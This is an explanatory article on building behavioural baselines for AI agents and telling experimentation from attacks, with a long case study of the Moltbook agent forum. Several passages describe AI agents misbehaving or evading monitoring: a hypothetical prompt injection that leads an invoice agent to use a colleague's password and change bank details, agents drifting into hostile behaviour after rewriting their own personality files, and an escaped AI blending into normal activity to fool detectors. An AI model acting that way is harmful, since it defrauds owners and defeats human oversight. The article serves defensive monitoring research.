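# Defining normal behaviour for large populations of AI agents and telling experiments from attacks

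## What a baseline is, and why unusual does not mean hostile

Anomaly detection is the search for data that depart from an expected pattern. Banks use it to spot stolen credit cards, engineers to spot failing machines, and computer security teams to spot intruders. Security software first builds a baseline, a description of expected behaviour that usually comes from records of past activity. It then compares new activity with the baseline and flags any departure as an anomaly, which may be harmless.

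For most of its history, the method monitored people and programs with fixed functions. A growing share of the monitored behaviour now comes from AI agents, which are programs built on a language model that choose and carry out their own steps, such as posting a message, running code or calling a tool (another piece of software that the agent can operate). TechRadar's *Enterprise AI needs a new model for behavioral intelligence*, an opinion piece by a security officer at the monitoring vendor Exabeam, cites a forecast by the research firm Gartner that 40% of business applications will contain task-specific agents by the end of 2026, up from fewer than 5% in 2025. The officer thinks most organisations have little idea what behaviour to expect from these agents. Exabeam has a commercial interest in that view, but *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*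 (2026) likewise finds that current frameworks for deploying agents do not keep baselines from one session to the next.

Agents also try unfamiliar things because their work requires it. When thousands do so at once, they produce many departures from the baseline, most of which may have nothing to do with an attack.

### One agent and three references for normal

A hypothetical company runs an agent that processes invoices. Every weekday at about 2 a.m., it opens some 400 invoices, matches each with a purchase order, writes the results into the accounting system and stops. Its trace, the recorded sequence of its inputs, tool calls and outputs, looks much the same from night to night. One Thursday, the agent starts at noon, opens 9,000 files, queries a supplier database for the first time and writes a short script that compares bank account numbers.

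Several explanations fit. The finance director may have asked for a search for duplicate payments. The company may have moved the agent to a newer language model that does the same task differently. Or an invoice may have contained a prompt injection, which is text placed where an agent will read it and written to make the agent follow the writer's instructions. How unusual Thursday's activity looks depends on what the security team compares it with.

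The hour, the volume, the database and the script that day are all new compared with the agent's own history. An agent's own history is the most common kind of baseline and the easiest to build, because the data accumulate automatically. Its obvious weakness is that any new assignment looks like trouble. It also becomes outdated through drift, a change over time in what is normal.

An agent can also be compared with its peer group, a set of agents with similar tasks, models or settings that serve as one another's baseline. If the company's other finance agents also opened thousands of files that Thursday, a year-end audit is a likelier explanation than a break-in. *ProvAgent* (2026), a threat-detection system, similarly uses a language model as an analyst to compare a suspicious entity with the most similar entity on record and with benign peers that carry the same label. The analyst is instructed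 that a mismatch with a similar entity does not automatically indicate an anomaly. Peer comparison can miss a problem that affects the whole group. If ten agents that run on the same model read the same poisoned document, they may all misbehave in the same way, and each will then look normal beside the other nine.

The remaining reference is the assigned task and its authorised scope, which is the set of systems, data and actions that both the task and the systems' owners permit. A manager can tell an agent to fetch a competitor's price list, but only the competitor can allow the agent into the server that holds it. For the invoice agent, the check is whether anybody asked it to search for duplicates and whether that search justifies using the supplier database. TechRadar gives a similar example. A finance agent in the accounting system is doing its job, but the same agent may pose a different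 level of risk in the software development or personnel systems.

*Intent-Aware Protection for AI Agents* (2026) points out that a request may conflict with an agent's purpose even if it matches no known attack and needs only capabilities the agent already has. It proposes building a profile of that purpose from the intentions of the organisation, the role and the developer. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) found five academic papers with designs for auditing an agent against a reference such as the user's task description, the query history or the agent's behaviour during a trial phase. Some of these designs have a language model judge whether each proposed action serves the declared task. None of the production systems in the review audited agents against such a reference. Part of the difficulty is surely that people write tasks loosely. For example,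 a user might write "Check for duplicate payments" without specifying which databases the agent may open. Someone has to specify them before software can check whether the agent stays within them.

### From audit records to behaviour analytics

The idea of comparing users with their own past behaviour is about as old as computer security monitoring. Dorothy Denning, a computer scientist at the research institute SRI International, gave it its standard form in *An Intrusion-Detection Model* (1987). She assumed that exploiting a system's vulnerabilities involves using the system abnormally, so abnormal patterns in its records could reveal a violation. For example, someone guessing passwords produces an unusual number of failed logins, and someone using a stolen account may log in at an odd hour or from an odd place.

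Denning's model starts from audit records, which list who did what to which file, program or device, and when. From these the system builds profiles, statistical descriptions of how a user or a group of users normally behaves. A simple profile holds the mean of some count and its standard deviation, a measure of how widely the count varies. The system reports a new value when it lies more than a chosen number *d* of standard deviations from the mean. Whatever the shape of the data, at most a fraction 1/*d*² of values can fall that far out, which for *d* = 4 is 6.25%. If the invoice agent opens an average of 400 files a night with a standard deviation of 25, then 9,000 files lie 344 standard deviations above the mean, whether the agent opened them for an audit or to steal them.

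Denning's premise that attacks involve abnormal behaviour does not imply that abnormal behaviour is an attack, and much of the later difficulty comes from reading it as though it did.

*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) describes two established strategies. Signature detection searches for behaviour defined in advance as bad. It works well against known attacks but has difficulty with new ones. Anomaly detection treats whatever is unusual for the user or machine as suspect, so it may catch new attacks and insiders who abuse legitimate privileges. Axelsson also notes that an attacker can gradually train such a system to accept illegitimate activity as normal. The experts interviewed for *Signals in the Noise* (2026), which is about detecting AI systems that have escaped human control, favoured anomaly detection for new threats. However, they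 described its record in cybersecurity as mixed and said that human-curated signatures had historically done better. One of them added that a sufficiently advanced AI could blend into normal behaviour.

In the 2010s vendors built Denning's profiles into commercial products called user behaviour analytics. These products record which systems each employee opens, when the employee logs in, how much data moves and which administrative actions follow. The approach relies on most people keeping predictable hours and using a stable set of applications from familiar places. TechRadar's piece explains why those regularities fail for agents, which may legitimately work at three in the morning, call dozens of services within seconds and pick their own route through a task. Behaviour therefore has to be judged against what is usual for the specific agent, and the old rules of thumb about night-time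 logins and sudden volume need replacing rather than tightening.

Anomalies also come in different types, and the type determines how much data a monitor has to examine to detect one. *Anomaly Detection* (Chandola, Banerjee and Kumar, 2009), a widely used survey of the field, describes three types.

- A point anomaly is a single observation that stands out from the rest, such as one very large purchase on a credit card. The 9,000 files are a point anomaly.
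- A contextual anomaly stands out only in its setting. Chandola and colleagues imagine a shopper who spends $100 a week but $1,000 in the week of Christmas; a $1,000 week in July is then an anomaly although the amount is familiar. An invoice agent that opens 9,000 files every December and then does so in May is the same case.
- In a collective anomaly the observations may each be ordinary, and only their occurrence together is odd. The survey's example is a stretch of a heart trace in which a common low value persists for too long.

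In a population of agents, the collective anomalies that matter are patterns that are unusual only when the actions of several agents are viewed together. Suppose one agent reads a customer list, another compresses a folder and a third uploads a file to an outside server, and each does such things daily. A monitor that scores agents one at a time misses the pattern, however sensitive its settings are. Chandola and colleagues observed that most algorithmic research had focused on simple anomalies, while the interesting ones in most applications were complex.

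Their survey also explains why the boundary of normal behaviour is hard to draw. No region covers every possible normal action, and cases near the edge can belong on either side. Attackers adapt to look normal, and reliable labels showing which past events were attacks are scarce. The survey mentions novelty detection, a related technique that suits agents rather well. It too looks for patterns that have not occurred before, but typically adds them to the model of normal behaviour once it has found them. This is right when an agent has discovered a better way to match invoices, but disastrous when an attacker controls the agent, because the attack then counts as normal. Software cannot tell these cases apart by novelty alone.

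### Usual or unusual, authorised or unauthorised

Experimentation means trying unfamiliar actions within the authorised scope. Exploitation means using a weakness, a deception or someone else's access to go beyond that scope. (The word has a different sense in the "explore-exploit trade-off" of reinforcement learning, the training of software by reward, where exploiting means repeating whatever has brought the most reward so far.) Both definitions depend on permission, whereas an anomaly depends on frequency, so there are four possible cases for the invoice agent, whose behaviour can be common or rare and, in either case, authorised or unauthorised.

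| | Within the authorised scope | Outside the authorised scope |
|---|---|---|
| Usual for this agent | It matches 400 invoices at two in the morning. | Every night since installation it has also copied supplier contracts to a developer's test server, which nobody approved. |
| Unusual for this agent | At the finance director's request it opens 9,000 files and writes a script to find duplicate payments. | A prompt injection in an invoice leads it to use a colleague's stored password and change one supplier's bank details. |

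An anomaly score distinguishes the rows of this table but not the columns. The nightly copying of contracts scores low because the baseline has included it from the first day. The director's search scores very high. The fraudulent change of bank details may well score lower than the director's search, since it is only one login and one edited field. A team that worked through its alerts from the highest score down would investigate the honest work first and might never reach the theft.

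Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson, network security researchers in Berkeley, made this argument in general form in *Outside the Closed World* (2010). They asked why machine learning had succeeded in product recommendation and spam filtering but was rarely used to find intrusions in real networks. One reason was what they called a semantic gap: the detector flags traffic that does not fit the profile, but the operator needs to know what the traffic means. That depends partly on local policy, which cannot be learned from traffic alone. Activity that a university tolerates may be forbidden in a company, and policies may differ between departments of one company. They also argued that learning methods are better at recognising things similar to what they have seen than at finding meaningful novelties. They did not reject machine learning for security, but advised researchers to pick a narrow target,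 state which threat they had in mind and work out why the detector produces its results.

A recent experiment shows how much the missing context can matter. In *From Noise to Signal*, Henshaw and Karmakar (2026) used 75 login scenarios, some normal, some anomalous and some borderline, to compare three language models with two other tools: Wazuh, a monitoring platform that works mainly by fixed rules, and the statistical detector in OpenSearch, a platform for searching and analysing logs. On the 20 borderline anomalous scenarios, the statistical detector caught 15%, the rules 20% and the best language model, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, 80%. The comparison is not quite even, because the language models also received a written description of each scenario and a set of behavioural cues. Some of their advantage must come from this extra context. Henshaw and Karmakar say that statistical detection finds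 deviations but does not directly determine whether the behaviour is plausible or malicious.

Canale and Soulis (2026), in *Detecting Shadow AI*, describe a running program by its behaviour (the processes it starts, the timing of its connections) and its identity (the names of the software and of the services it contacts). Two programs are behavioural twins if they have the same behaviour but different identities. A detector that takes only behaviour as its input must give twins the same verdict, however well it analyses that behaviour. If one twin should raise an alarm and the other should not, the detector is wrong about one of them. In their test on a single workstation, two rules based on program structure flagged every harmless twin, while a detector that also looked up the remote service flagged none.

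Canale and Soulis were trying to find unapproved AI agents on company laptops, not attacks, and they concede that real agents may differ from ordinary automation in timing or other details that a richer behavioural detector could use. They write that whether a tool is authorised is "a property of identity and policy, not of behaviour", and the same reasoning applies to whether an action is permitted. A security tester with a signed contract and a thief without one can run the same commands with the same tool at the same speed. To tell an experiment from an attack, a monitor therefore needs information from outside the trace: who gave the task, what it allowed, and whether the owner of the target agreed.

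### Why most alarms are false when attacks are rare

Even a detector that rarely mistakes harmless behaviour for hostile behaviour can produce mostly false alarms if attacks are rare enough. The base rate is the share of all monitored events that are attacks. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless events that the detector flags. Precision is the share of flagged events that are attacks. At a precision of 10%, an analyst who checks every alarm investigates nine harmless events for every real attack.

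Bayes' rule, the theorem that turns the probability of an alarm given an attack into the probability of an attack given an alarm, connects them:

$$P(\text{attack}\mid\text{alarm})=\frac{P(\text{attack})\,P(\text{alarm}\mid\text{attack})}{P(\text{attack})\,P(\text{alarm}\mid\text{attack})+P(\text{harmless})\,P(\text{alarm}\mid\text{harmless})}$$

If a platform's agents run 1,000,000 sessions a day and 100 of them are attacks, a detector that catches 99% of attacks will raise 99 true alarms a day. With a false-positive rate of 1%, it will also raise 9,999 false alarms from the 999,900 harmless sessions. Its precision, the share of alarms that are attacks, is therefore 99 divided by 10,098, or about 1%.

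Improving the catch rate hardly helps, since catching all 100 attacks would add only one true alarm, so the false-positive rate has to fall. For half of the alarms to be real, the detector can raise only 99 false alarms across the 999,900 harmless sessions. That is a false-positive rate of about 0.01%, a hundredth of the earlier rate.

Axelsson applied this argument to intrusion detection and called the mistake by its usual name, the base-rate fallacy. His first example was a medical test that is 99% accurate for a disease that one person in 10,000 has. Someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill. His computer example was a small site that produces 1,000,000 audit records a day and suffers two intrusions, each of which affects ten records. With a perfect catch rate and a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000, about two thirds of the alarms are genuine. With the same false-alarm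 rate but a 70% catch rate, 58% are genuine. If the false-alarm rate rises to 1 in 1,000, only about 2% are genuine, even with every intrusion caught. Axelsson thought that an operator would soon learn to ignore such a system. Based on studies of operators in power stations and paper mills, he also thought most people would not put up with a system in which even half the alarms were false.

He acknowledged the limits of his result. The frequencies were assumptions, and the model had one kind of intrusion and a fixed unit of ten records, whereas an impostor who stays in a system for weeks leaves far more evidence. He also wrote that proving detectors could not reach the necessary standard would take as much work as proving they could. For agents, the choice of unit matters a lot because a monitor can count single tool calls, whole sessions or joint activity by a group, and each choice gives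 a different base rate.

False positives are still a problem for newer software. Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, simulated a company with 200 employees and 415,040 logged events a day. Behaviour baselines for each person, device, service, job and container found 56% of the attacks but also produced 317 false positives a day. That is fewer than one per thousand events, but more than the analysts in the simulation could read. When Canale allowed only ten false positives a day, the baselines found 7% of the attacks. A system that added tuned rules and combined weak signals about linked people, machines and services found 71% within the same allowance. The low base rate of attacks therefore doesn't make detection futile, but it favours methods that wait for several pieces of evidence to agree. However, the simulated company had ideal logs, and on the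 study's one real set of login records, the same family of methods found the intruders within the allowance only once. Monitoring ten times as many machines and users also halved the share of attacks found within the allowance, which is a problem for monitoring large populations.

High scores in a balanced test can hide this problem. The percentages that Henshaw and Karmakar published for Llama imply that the test had 51 anomalous scenarios and 24 normal ones, and that the model wrongly flagged two of the normal ones. Of its 47 alarms, 45 were correct. But two in 24 is a false-positive rate of about 8%, which on the imaginary platform with its million sessions would mean some 83,000 false alarms a day against 88 true ones. A sample of 24 is far too small to establish the rate, which could be much lower on ordinary traffic, or to show that it is anywhere near 0.01%.

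Organisations can instead change how they respond to alarms. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* starts from the same dilemma: acting on every signal is costly, but ignoring the signals makes the detector useless. It proposes waiting-time policies, under which a company does not respond to each signal immediately. Some delay may be acceptable with a human intruder, but much less so with an agent that calls dozens of services within seconds.

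In 2000, Axelsson discussed a large evaluation of intrusion detectors for DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department. The detectors caught far fewer unfamiliar attacks than familiar ones, but their false alarms did not increase. Axelsson suspected that false alarms stayed level because the test varied the attacks and kept the harmless background traffic the same, so no detector had to cope with behaviour that was both new and innocent. His side remark is more important for populations of agents that learn and try things out, because they produce new and innocent behaviour every day. A false-positive rate measured on last month's routine is a poor guide to how many alarms that behaviour will set off.

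## Moltbook: inferring who is acting from the timing of posts

Moltbook is a Reddit-style discussion forum that its operators intended only for AI agents. It opened on 28 January 2026. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) counts more than 150,000 registered agents within 72 hours and nearly 43,000 posts on 31 January alone. The accounts debated whether they were conscious, announced a religion about crustaceans and declared humanity obsolete. People around the world shared screenshots of these posts as evidence that machines had minds of their own. Judging whether such posts were normal for agents first required knowing whether the agents had come up with them or people had told the agents what to write.

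### How an agent comes to post

Most of the agents seem to have run on OpenClaw, an open-source program released in November 2025. It connects any language model to tools and to a set of text files that hold the agent's personality, memory and routine tasks (Lewis 2026, *Autoreflection*). A timer called the heartbeat wakes the agent at intervals. OpenClaw's documentation gives a default of 30 minutes, or an hour for some ways of logging in to Anthropic's models, but owners can change the interval.

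An owner connects an agent to Moltbook by installing an instruction file from the site. According to *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026), the file tells the agent to add Moltbook to its heartbeat routine. At later wake-ups, the agent downloads a second file from Moltbook's server and works through a checklist that has it read the feed and perhaps comment or write a post. All the agents share these files, which at first set a minimum of four hours between visits.

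The heartbeat is only one way a post can start. An owner can tell the agent at any hour to post something, and a mention by another account can trigger an immediate reply. Anyone with the account's key, a kind of password for programs, can also post directly to the site without using a language model.

### The exposed database

On 31 January, researchers at the security company Wiz discovered that anyone could obtain these keys. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* describes finding a database credential in the code that the site sent to every visitor's browser. Such a credential is safe to publish if the database limits what its holder can read and change, but Moltbook had set no limits. Wiz could read 1.5 million agent keys, 35,000 email addresses and 4,060 private conversations, and could rewrite existing posts. Moltbook fixed the last vulnerability at 01:00 UTC on 1 February, about three hours after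 Wiz first reported the problem. Before the fixes, a stranger could have posted under any agent's name, so a single account's history might mix the behaviour of several actors.

The database listed about 17,000 human owners for the 1.5 million registered agents, an average of 88 each. One person could register any number of agents with a short loop of code, and Moltbook could not check whether an "agent" was a program. According to Fortune (2026), Gal Nagli, head of threat exposure at Wiz, said nobody could verify whether a given post was written by an agent or by a person posing as one.

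The ratio of 88 to 1 is based on registrations, most of which never led to a post. Li found that only 55,932 accounts had written anything by 10 February. Zerhoudi and colleagues, who collected data until 9 March, linked agent profiles to 106,916 accounts on X and found only eight that controlled more than one agent. Their conclusion that Moltbook had no bot farms seems too strong, because 71% of those X accounts had a default picture and no biography, and one person with fifty throwaway accounts would look like fifty owners. The number of people behind the active agents remains unknown.

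### Why detectors of social bots do not transfer

On a platform for people, automated accounts are anomalies against a baseline of human behaviour. Researchers have spent more than a decade learning to spot them by their timing, language and networks of contacts. An account that posts around the clock, or replies faster than a person can type, is probably a bot.

On Moltbook, ordinary members have those traits. Lewis found that an agent named Dominus published a 601-character comment 0.43 seconds after its previous one. That speed would be suspicious on X, but on Moltbook it is reassuring because it shows that a program sent the comment. Lewis takes such machine signatures to rule out human puppeteering. They rule out a person posting by hand, but an owner could still have told the program what to say.

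Bot detectors also learn from accounts that investigators have already labelled as human or automated, but Moltbook had no such labels. *Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community* (2026), which examined claims about identity on the forum, did not independently check that the accounts were non-human. It names the lack of a comparable sample from a human platform as its most important gap. Li, of Tsinghua University in Beijing, therefore reversed the usual task and looked for signs of people among the bots.

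### Scoring how regular an account is

Li reasoned that an agent left to its heartbeat should post at fairly even intervals, while an owner who steps in will do so at odd moments. The coefficient of variation (CoV) measures how uneven the intervals are:

$$\text{CoV}=\frac{\text{standard deviation of the gaps between posts}}{\text{mean gap}}$$

Dividing by the mean puts fast and slow accounts on the same scale. For example, an account whose six posts are 4.0, 4.2, 3.9, 4.1 and 3.8 hours apart has a mean gap of 4.0 hours, a standard deviation of 0.14 hours and a CoV of about 0.04. A second account, with gaps of 0.2, 9, 0.5, 14 and 1.3 hours, has a similar mean of 5.0 hours, but its standard deviation is about 5.5 hours and its CoV about 1.1. If posts arrive completely at random, so that the time since the last post doesn't affect when the next one comes, the standard deviation equals the mean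 and the CoV is 1.

Li labelled accounts below 0.5 as autonomous, those above 1.0 as human-influenced, and those in between as ambiguous. The calculation uses only posts, because comments are often reactions to other accounts, and it excludes gaps shorter than one second because they probably come from duplicate posts. Only 9,838 of the 55,932 authors had the minimum of five posts required. Li labelled 15.3% of these as autonomous, 29.9% as ambiguous and 54.8% as human-influenced.

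The last figure covers only 5,387 accounts, just under 10% of all authors. The method cannot classify the 82% who posted less often. The median CoV was 1.08, so many accounts are close to the threshold between ambiguous and human-influenced. Li moved the thresholds by 0.1 in each direction and reports that the patterns persisted.

Other choices affected the results more. The first version of the paper, dated 7 February, required only three posts and covered a shorter period. It classified 26.5% of accounts as autonomous and 36.8% as human-influenced. In the version from five days later, the human-influenced share was 18 percentage points higher. Li attributes the change to removing comment times and to a longer observation period, in which accounts that had seemed regular proved irregular.

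### Irregular agents and punctual people

Inferring human involvement from uneven timing assumes that agents post at regular intervals when nobody interferes, but they might not for many reasons. Li acknowledges that interest in the platform may vary over time, that agents have different configured personalities, and that the computers hosting them can have technical trouble. For instance, a laptop may shut down overnight. An owner's paid allowance of model use may also run out, the site may reject a request and force a retry, or the agent may read the feed and decide not to post.

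The table shows some of these effects, calculated for hypothetical accounts. No person prompts the agent in the first five accounts.

| Account | CoV | Label under Li's thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| Agent posts at every four-hour wake-up | 0 | Autonomous |
| Agent wakes every four hours and posts at a random half of its wake-ups | about 0.7 | Ambiguous |
| Agent publishes three posts, a minute apart, at every four-hour wake-up | about 1.4 | Human-influenced |
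| Agent posts every four hours for twelve days, apart from one 48-hour gap while the site is down | about 1.2 | Human-influenced |
| Agent leaves 20 gaps of four hours, then 100 gaps of half an hour after its instructions change | about 1.2 | Human-influenced |
| Person writes every post and has a script publish one every four hours | 0 | Autonomous |

As the second row illustrates, an agent that posts at each wake-up with probability *p*, independently of what it did before, has a CoV of √(1 − *p*). It therefore has to post at more than three quarters of its wake-ups to count as autonomous, although the instructions leave it free to post or not. Skipped posts alone could account for much of the ambiguous group.

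The fifth row resembles a real event. Zerhoudi and colleagues compared archived copies of the shared files and found that Moltbook cut the interval between visits from four hours to 30 minutes on 5 February, in the middle of Li's fourteen days. An agent that followed both instructions to the minute would look erratic over the whole period.

Zerhoudi and colleagues also measured the 100 most active accounts that were still running in March. Using their own CoV cut-off of 0.7, they classed 99 as irregular. Yet these accounts were plainly automated, with median gaps under four minutes and a quarter of all gaps under one second. They acted in rapid bursts and then fell idle, which produces a high CoV. The comparison with Li is loose, since Zerhoudi and colleagues counted comments as well as posts and kept the sub-second gaps. Their result still shows that heavily automated accounts can act at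 irregular intervals.

*Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026) documents the cause of the irregularity in one case. Researchers ran their own agents on Moltbook for a week, with a session every 20 minutes. When a server ran short of resources or the site's limits blocked a session, the researchers restarted it by hand, sometimes at a different frequency. These restarts affected the timing, but the researchers made them only to get the agents running again.

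### What the shutdown can and cannot validate

Li had no accounts with known operators against which to check the timing score, so used an outage instead. Moltbook went offline after the security breach, and when it returned at 13:25 UTC on 3 February it had cancelled every agent's login. Li argued that if the score captures human involvement, accounts with people behind them should come back at a different time from the rest. In the first six hours, 87.7% of the accounts that posted were irregular, compared with 36.9% overall. Li calls this the strongest validation of the method.

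Li also computed the autonomous share for successive three-day windows. It was 9.2% from 30 January to 2 February, 47.9% from 3 to 6 February (among 1,266 accounts) and 39.3% from 7 to 10 February (among 3,386).

The six-hour figure and the 47.9% can both be correct, because irregular accounts may have returned first and regular ones over the next few days. Li's explanations of them are harder to reconcile. Li explains the six-hour figure by saying that all agents had lost their logins and that even the regular ones needed an owner to notice the outage and reconnect them. But Li attributes the 47.9% to "heartbeat-driven agents that required no manual reconfiguration" and resumed before human operators returned. No such agents could exist if the reset applied to everyone, and any that escaped it should have been posting in the first six hours.

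The more coherent reading is that every returning account had an owner who reconnected it. The time of return then measures how closely the owner was watching the site, but an attentive owner may still leave all the writing to the agent. Li also took an early wave of irregular accounts and a later wave of regular ones as support for the method, so it is unclear what result would have counted against it.

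The 36.9% also seems to be out of date. It is close to the 36.8% in Li's first version, which gives the same two percentages and the same test statistic for the shutdown. The overall share is 54.8% under the revised rules, so Li seems not to have rerun the test after changing the classification. The difference between 87.7% and 54.8% would still be large.

The outage alone could have produced much of that difference. Any account that posted both before and after the shutdown has one very long gap in its record, and the fourth row of the table shows that a single such gap can push an agent that otherwise posts at perfectly regular intervals above 1.0. Li describes removing only gaps under one second. Accounts that posted within six hours of the restart would then look irregular, whoever was running them, if they had also been active before the shutdown. The three-day windows after the restart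 contain no such gap, which may partly explain why their autonomous share is so much higher than the 15.3% for the full fourteen days. The 9.2% before the shutdown needs some other explanation, perhaps a rush of owners trying out something new.

The length of the outage is uncertain. Li gives it as 44 hours, but the start and end times in the methods, 17:35 UTC on 31 January and 13:25 on 3 February, are 68 hours apart. The paper's introduction says the site went offline on 1 February, which would fit 44 hours. Wiz's timeline also supports 1 February, since its researchers were still altering a post after midnight.

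### No match with content or ownership

If irregular timing means that a person is steering, irregular accounts might also differ in other ways, such as advertising more or belonging to owners with disposable X accounts. The first version of Li's paper reported such differences. The share of agents whose owners had no followers on X rose from 18.3% among the most regular accounts to 28.5% among the most irregular, and the score for promotional and similar content doubled. Li took these differences as evidence that the timing score was more than noise, reasoning that random variation would not be systematically related to content or owners.

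The relationship disappeared in the second version, where Li used more data and found no significant association between timing and either content or ownership. Cramér's V, a measure of association that runs from 0 for none to 1 for complete, was 0.04 in both cases. Li now interprets the result as a sign that the three signals capture separate dimensions of human involvement. That is possible, since an owner can schedule advertisements or improvise philosophical posts, but by the standard of the first version, noise would produce the same result.

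The second version still claims that irregular accounts concentrate in clusters of spam and promotion. However, it reports the same 158 clusters as the first version, with the same sizes where it gives them, even though it covers more than twice as many posts. Li acknowledges working under extreme time pressure and using AI tools for much of the collection and analysis, and warns that errors may remain.

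The paper's best-known conclusion, that people were behind the viral stories, depends on the same scores. Li traced six themes, including consciousness, the crustacean religion and hostility to humans, to the first account that raised each. None of those accounts was clearly autonomous, but Li could score only four of the six, and only 15.3% of all scored accounts were autonomous. Four accounts drawn at random would include no autonomous one about half the time (0.847⁴ ≈ 0.51). Li also notes that all six themes became rarer after the restart, but the mix of active accounts had also changed by then. Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whom Li cites, provides better evidence. He traced several of the most widely shared screenshots to human marketing accounts or to posts that did not exist on the site.

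### Why "autonomous" does not mean "harmless"

Even a perfect timing score would only separate posts triggered by a schedule from posts triggered by a person. It would not show whether the behaviour was permitted. An owner can write a malicious instruction into an agent's files once and never touch it again, and a prompt injection in the feed can redirect an agent that wakes exactly on time. The four accounts that produced about a third of the comments Li first collected were almost certainly running scripts, but they were still unwelcome. Nuisance accounts that run on a schedule also post more, since the median autonomous account published 11.3 posts a day, compared with 5.0 for the median human-influenced account.

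One of Li's own examples also supports this, because it may well have been spam posted on a timer. A cluster of 156 posts with a 64% autonomous share contained what Li describes as technical discussion of "CLAW Mint". Zerhoudi and colleagues found that 64% of the posts in Moltbook's largest community were automated commands to mint cryptocurrency tokens, and their sample command is for a token named "claw".

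Human involvement is also a poor sign of hostility. Li states that the method cannot distinguish malicious manipulation from an owner's harmless testing, ordinary collaboration between a person and an agent, or performance art. Most people who joined Moltbook in its first week were presumably experimenting, and an owner who prompts a new agent five times in an evening to see what it will do gets a high score.

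The record that would show who triggered a post is on the owner's side, where OpenClaw runs the agent and receives both the heartbeat and the owner's messages. Moltbook receives only the finished post. Even with the owner's record, an observer would need to know what the person was doing and with what permission. The Wiz researcher who overwrote a live post did so by hand, without Moltbook's prior authorisation. He titled the altered post as a disclosure test and reported the flaw, and Moltbook had blocked further edits within 15 minutes.

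## Moltbook: a baseline that moves while agents learn

Within four days of Moltbook's launch, two researchers at Simula, a Norwegian research institute, had set up a tool to record its posts. According to Simula's *New security risks emerge when AI agents interact at scale*, experimentation and manipulation dominated at first, while spam and cryptocurrency posts increased later. Nearly 20% of the posts they analysed concerned cryptocurrency or AI-driven finance. A monitor trained on posts from the first days would soon have flagged much of the feed as abnormal, whether or not anyone was attacking.

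Posts also received fewer replies over time. In *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook*, Chen, Guan and colleagues (2026) analysed 231,080 non-spam posts from the first three weeks. The average post received 31.7 comments in the period up to 6 February, 8.3 from 7 to 9 February and 1.7 from 10 to 16 February. In the last period, more than half of the posts received no comments.

### When conversation was the anomaly

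Ayan (2026, *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform*) collected 2.19 million posts from the site's first two months and found that 62.8% were token transactions. Most were short commands in MBC-20, a protocol that outside developers had adapted from one used on Bitcoin. A typical command gives the protocol, the operation ("mint"), the token and an amount. Software outside Moltbook reads the post and credits the tokens to the agent. The median transaction was 78 characters long and the median conversational post was 630. Fewer than 4% of the agents who posted wrote both kinds of post.

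On 9 February, the busiest day in Ayan's data, 96% of the 371,221 posts were transactions and 14,737 were conversation. A detector that flags any kind of post making up less than 5% of the feed would have flagged every conversational post that day and let every minting command through. By March, conversation made up about half of the daily posts, so a detector still using the February frequencies would have flagged about half the feed.

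The majority behaviour was also unwelcome. Chen and colleagues compared collections from 9 and 16 February and found that Moltbook had deleted 57,093 posts in between, 86.8% of which matched their keywords for spam, mainly token minting. Minting would look normal in a baseline built before the deletions but rare in one built from the later collection, where only 1% of the posts from 7 to 9 February were spam.

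How researchers collected the data also affects what looks normal. Chen and colleagues counted 57,113 posts for 9 February, less than a sixth of Ayan's figure, but they first collected data that day and may have missed its last hours. Zerhoudi and colleagues put the surge on 11 and 12 February, with up to 148,897 posts a day. *The Moltbook Files* (Brach, Beltoft and colleagues, 2026) stops before the surge, on 7 February, and one of the earlier datasets it lists ends on 31 January.

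*Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) nevertheless found that the average content of the forum's posts stabilised quickly. The study represents each post as an embedding, a list of numbers that a language model computes so that texts with similar meanings have similar numbers. It compares embeddings by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two point in the same direction and around 0 when they are unrelated. After the initial burst, the average embedding of one day's posts was almost identical to the next day's, although individual posts remained very different from one another.

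*Measuring Collective Semantic Change in Populations of Language Model Agents* (Kopteva, 2026) helps explain how a changing feed can have such a steady average. Kopteva sampled up to 750 posts at a time in April and May, with the schedule, measurements and controls fixed in advance. Her sample averages shared a large common component, which can hide smaller differences. After she subtracted it, the averages for posts of a given age lost much of their similarity within several hours. She also found no strong weekly cycle, so comparing a Monday with earlier Mondays, as office monitoring often does, would not help much here.

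### Did the agents learn?

Drift on Moltbook could come from agents learning, agents joining or leaving, a change to the model or instructions that many agents share, or an attacker gradually shifting behaviour. These causes call for different responses, but they can look the same in a count of posts.

OpenClaw agents can change their behaviour without anyone retraining the language model. As *How do AI agents talk about science and research?* (2026) explains, an agent starts each session by reading its log for that day and the day before, and it can add new skills from a marketplace called ClawHub. *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* attributes behaviour mainly to the file that holds the agent's personality and much less to social feedback. But an agent with permission to edit that file can rewrite its own personality, and the paper cites documented cases where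 this led to drift and hostile behaviour.

Chen, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agents Teach Each Other*, looked for signs of learning in 28,683 posts and in 138 comments from five threads. They distinguish conversation that only resembles teaching from operational adaptation, in which an exchange changes what an agent does, and from cognitive learning, which involves real understanding. In the comments, 22% affirmed what another agent had shared, 18% extended it and 12% applied it. One comment in the last group read "Saving this to my local learnings". The study mainly documents conversation that resembles teaching, finds some evidence of adaptation and makes no claim about understanding.

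Monitoring has to detect when agents adapt, and an agent's announcement that it has saved a tip is weak evidence that it has adapted. An observer would need the agent's memory file and later traces to know whether the tip changed anything. If it did, the new behaviour could easily look suspicious. One of the forum's most popular posts described a skill that turns a medical newsletter received by email into a podcast. An agent that picked up this skill would start reading a mailbox and producing audio files, perhaps for the first time, and its owner might be very happy with the change.

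*MoltNet* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) makes a stronger claim, that agents adopt the habits of their communities and respond to rewards. The researchers took ten representative posts from each of 90 communities and asked a language model whether they followed a common template. The model found a clear template in 91% of the communities. But the researchers had chosen the posts closest to the centre of a cluster of similar posts, so some uniformity was guaranteed. The templates also differed between communities, which fits adaptation but would also happen if different kinds of agents had joined different communities.

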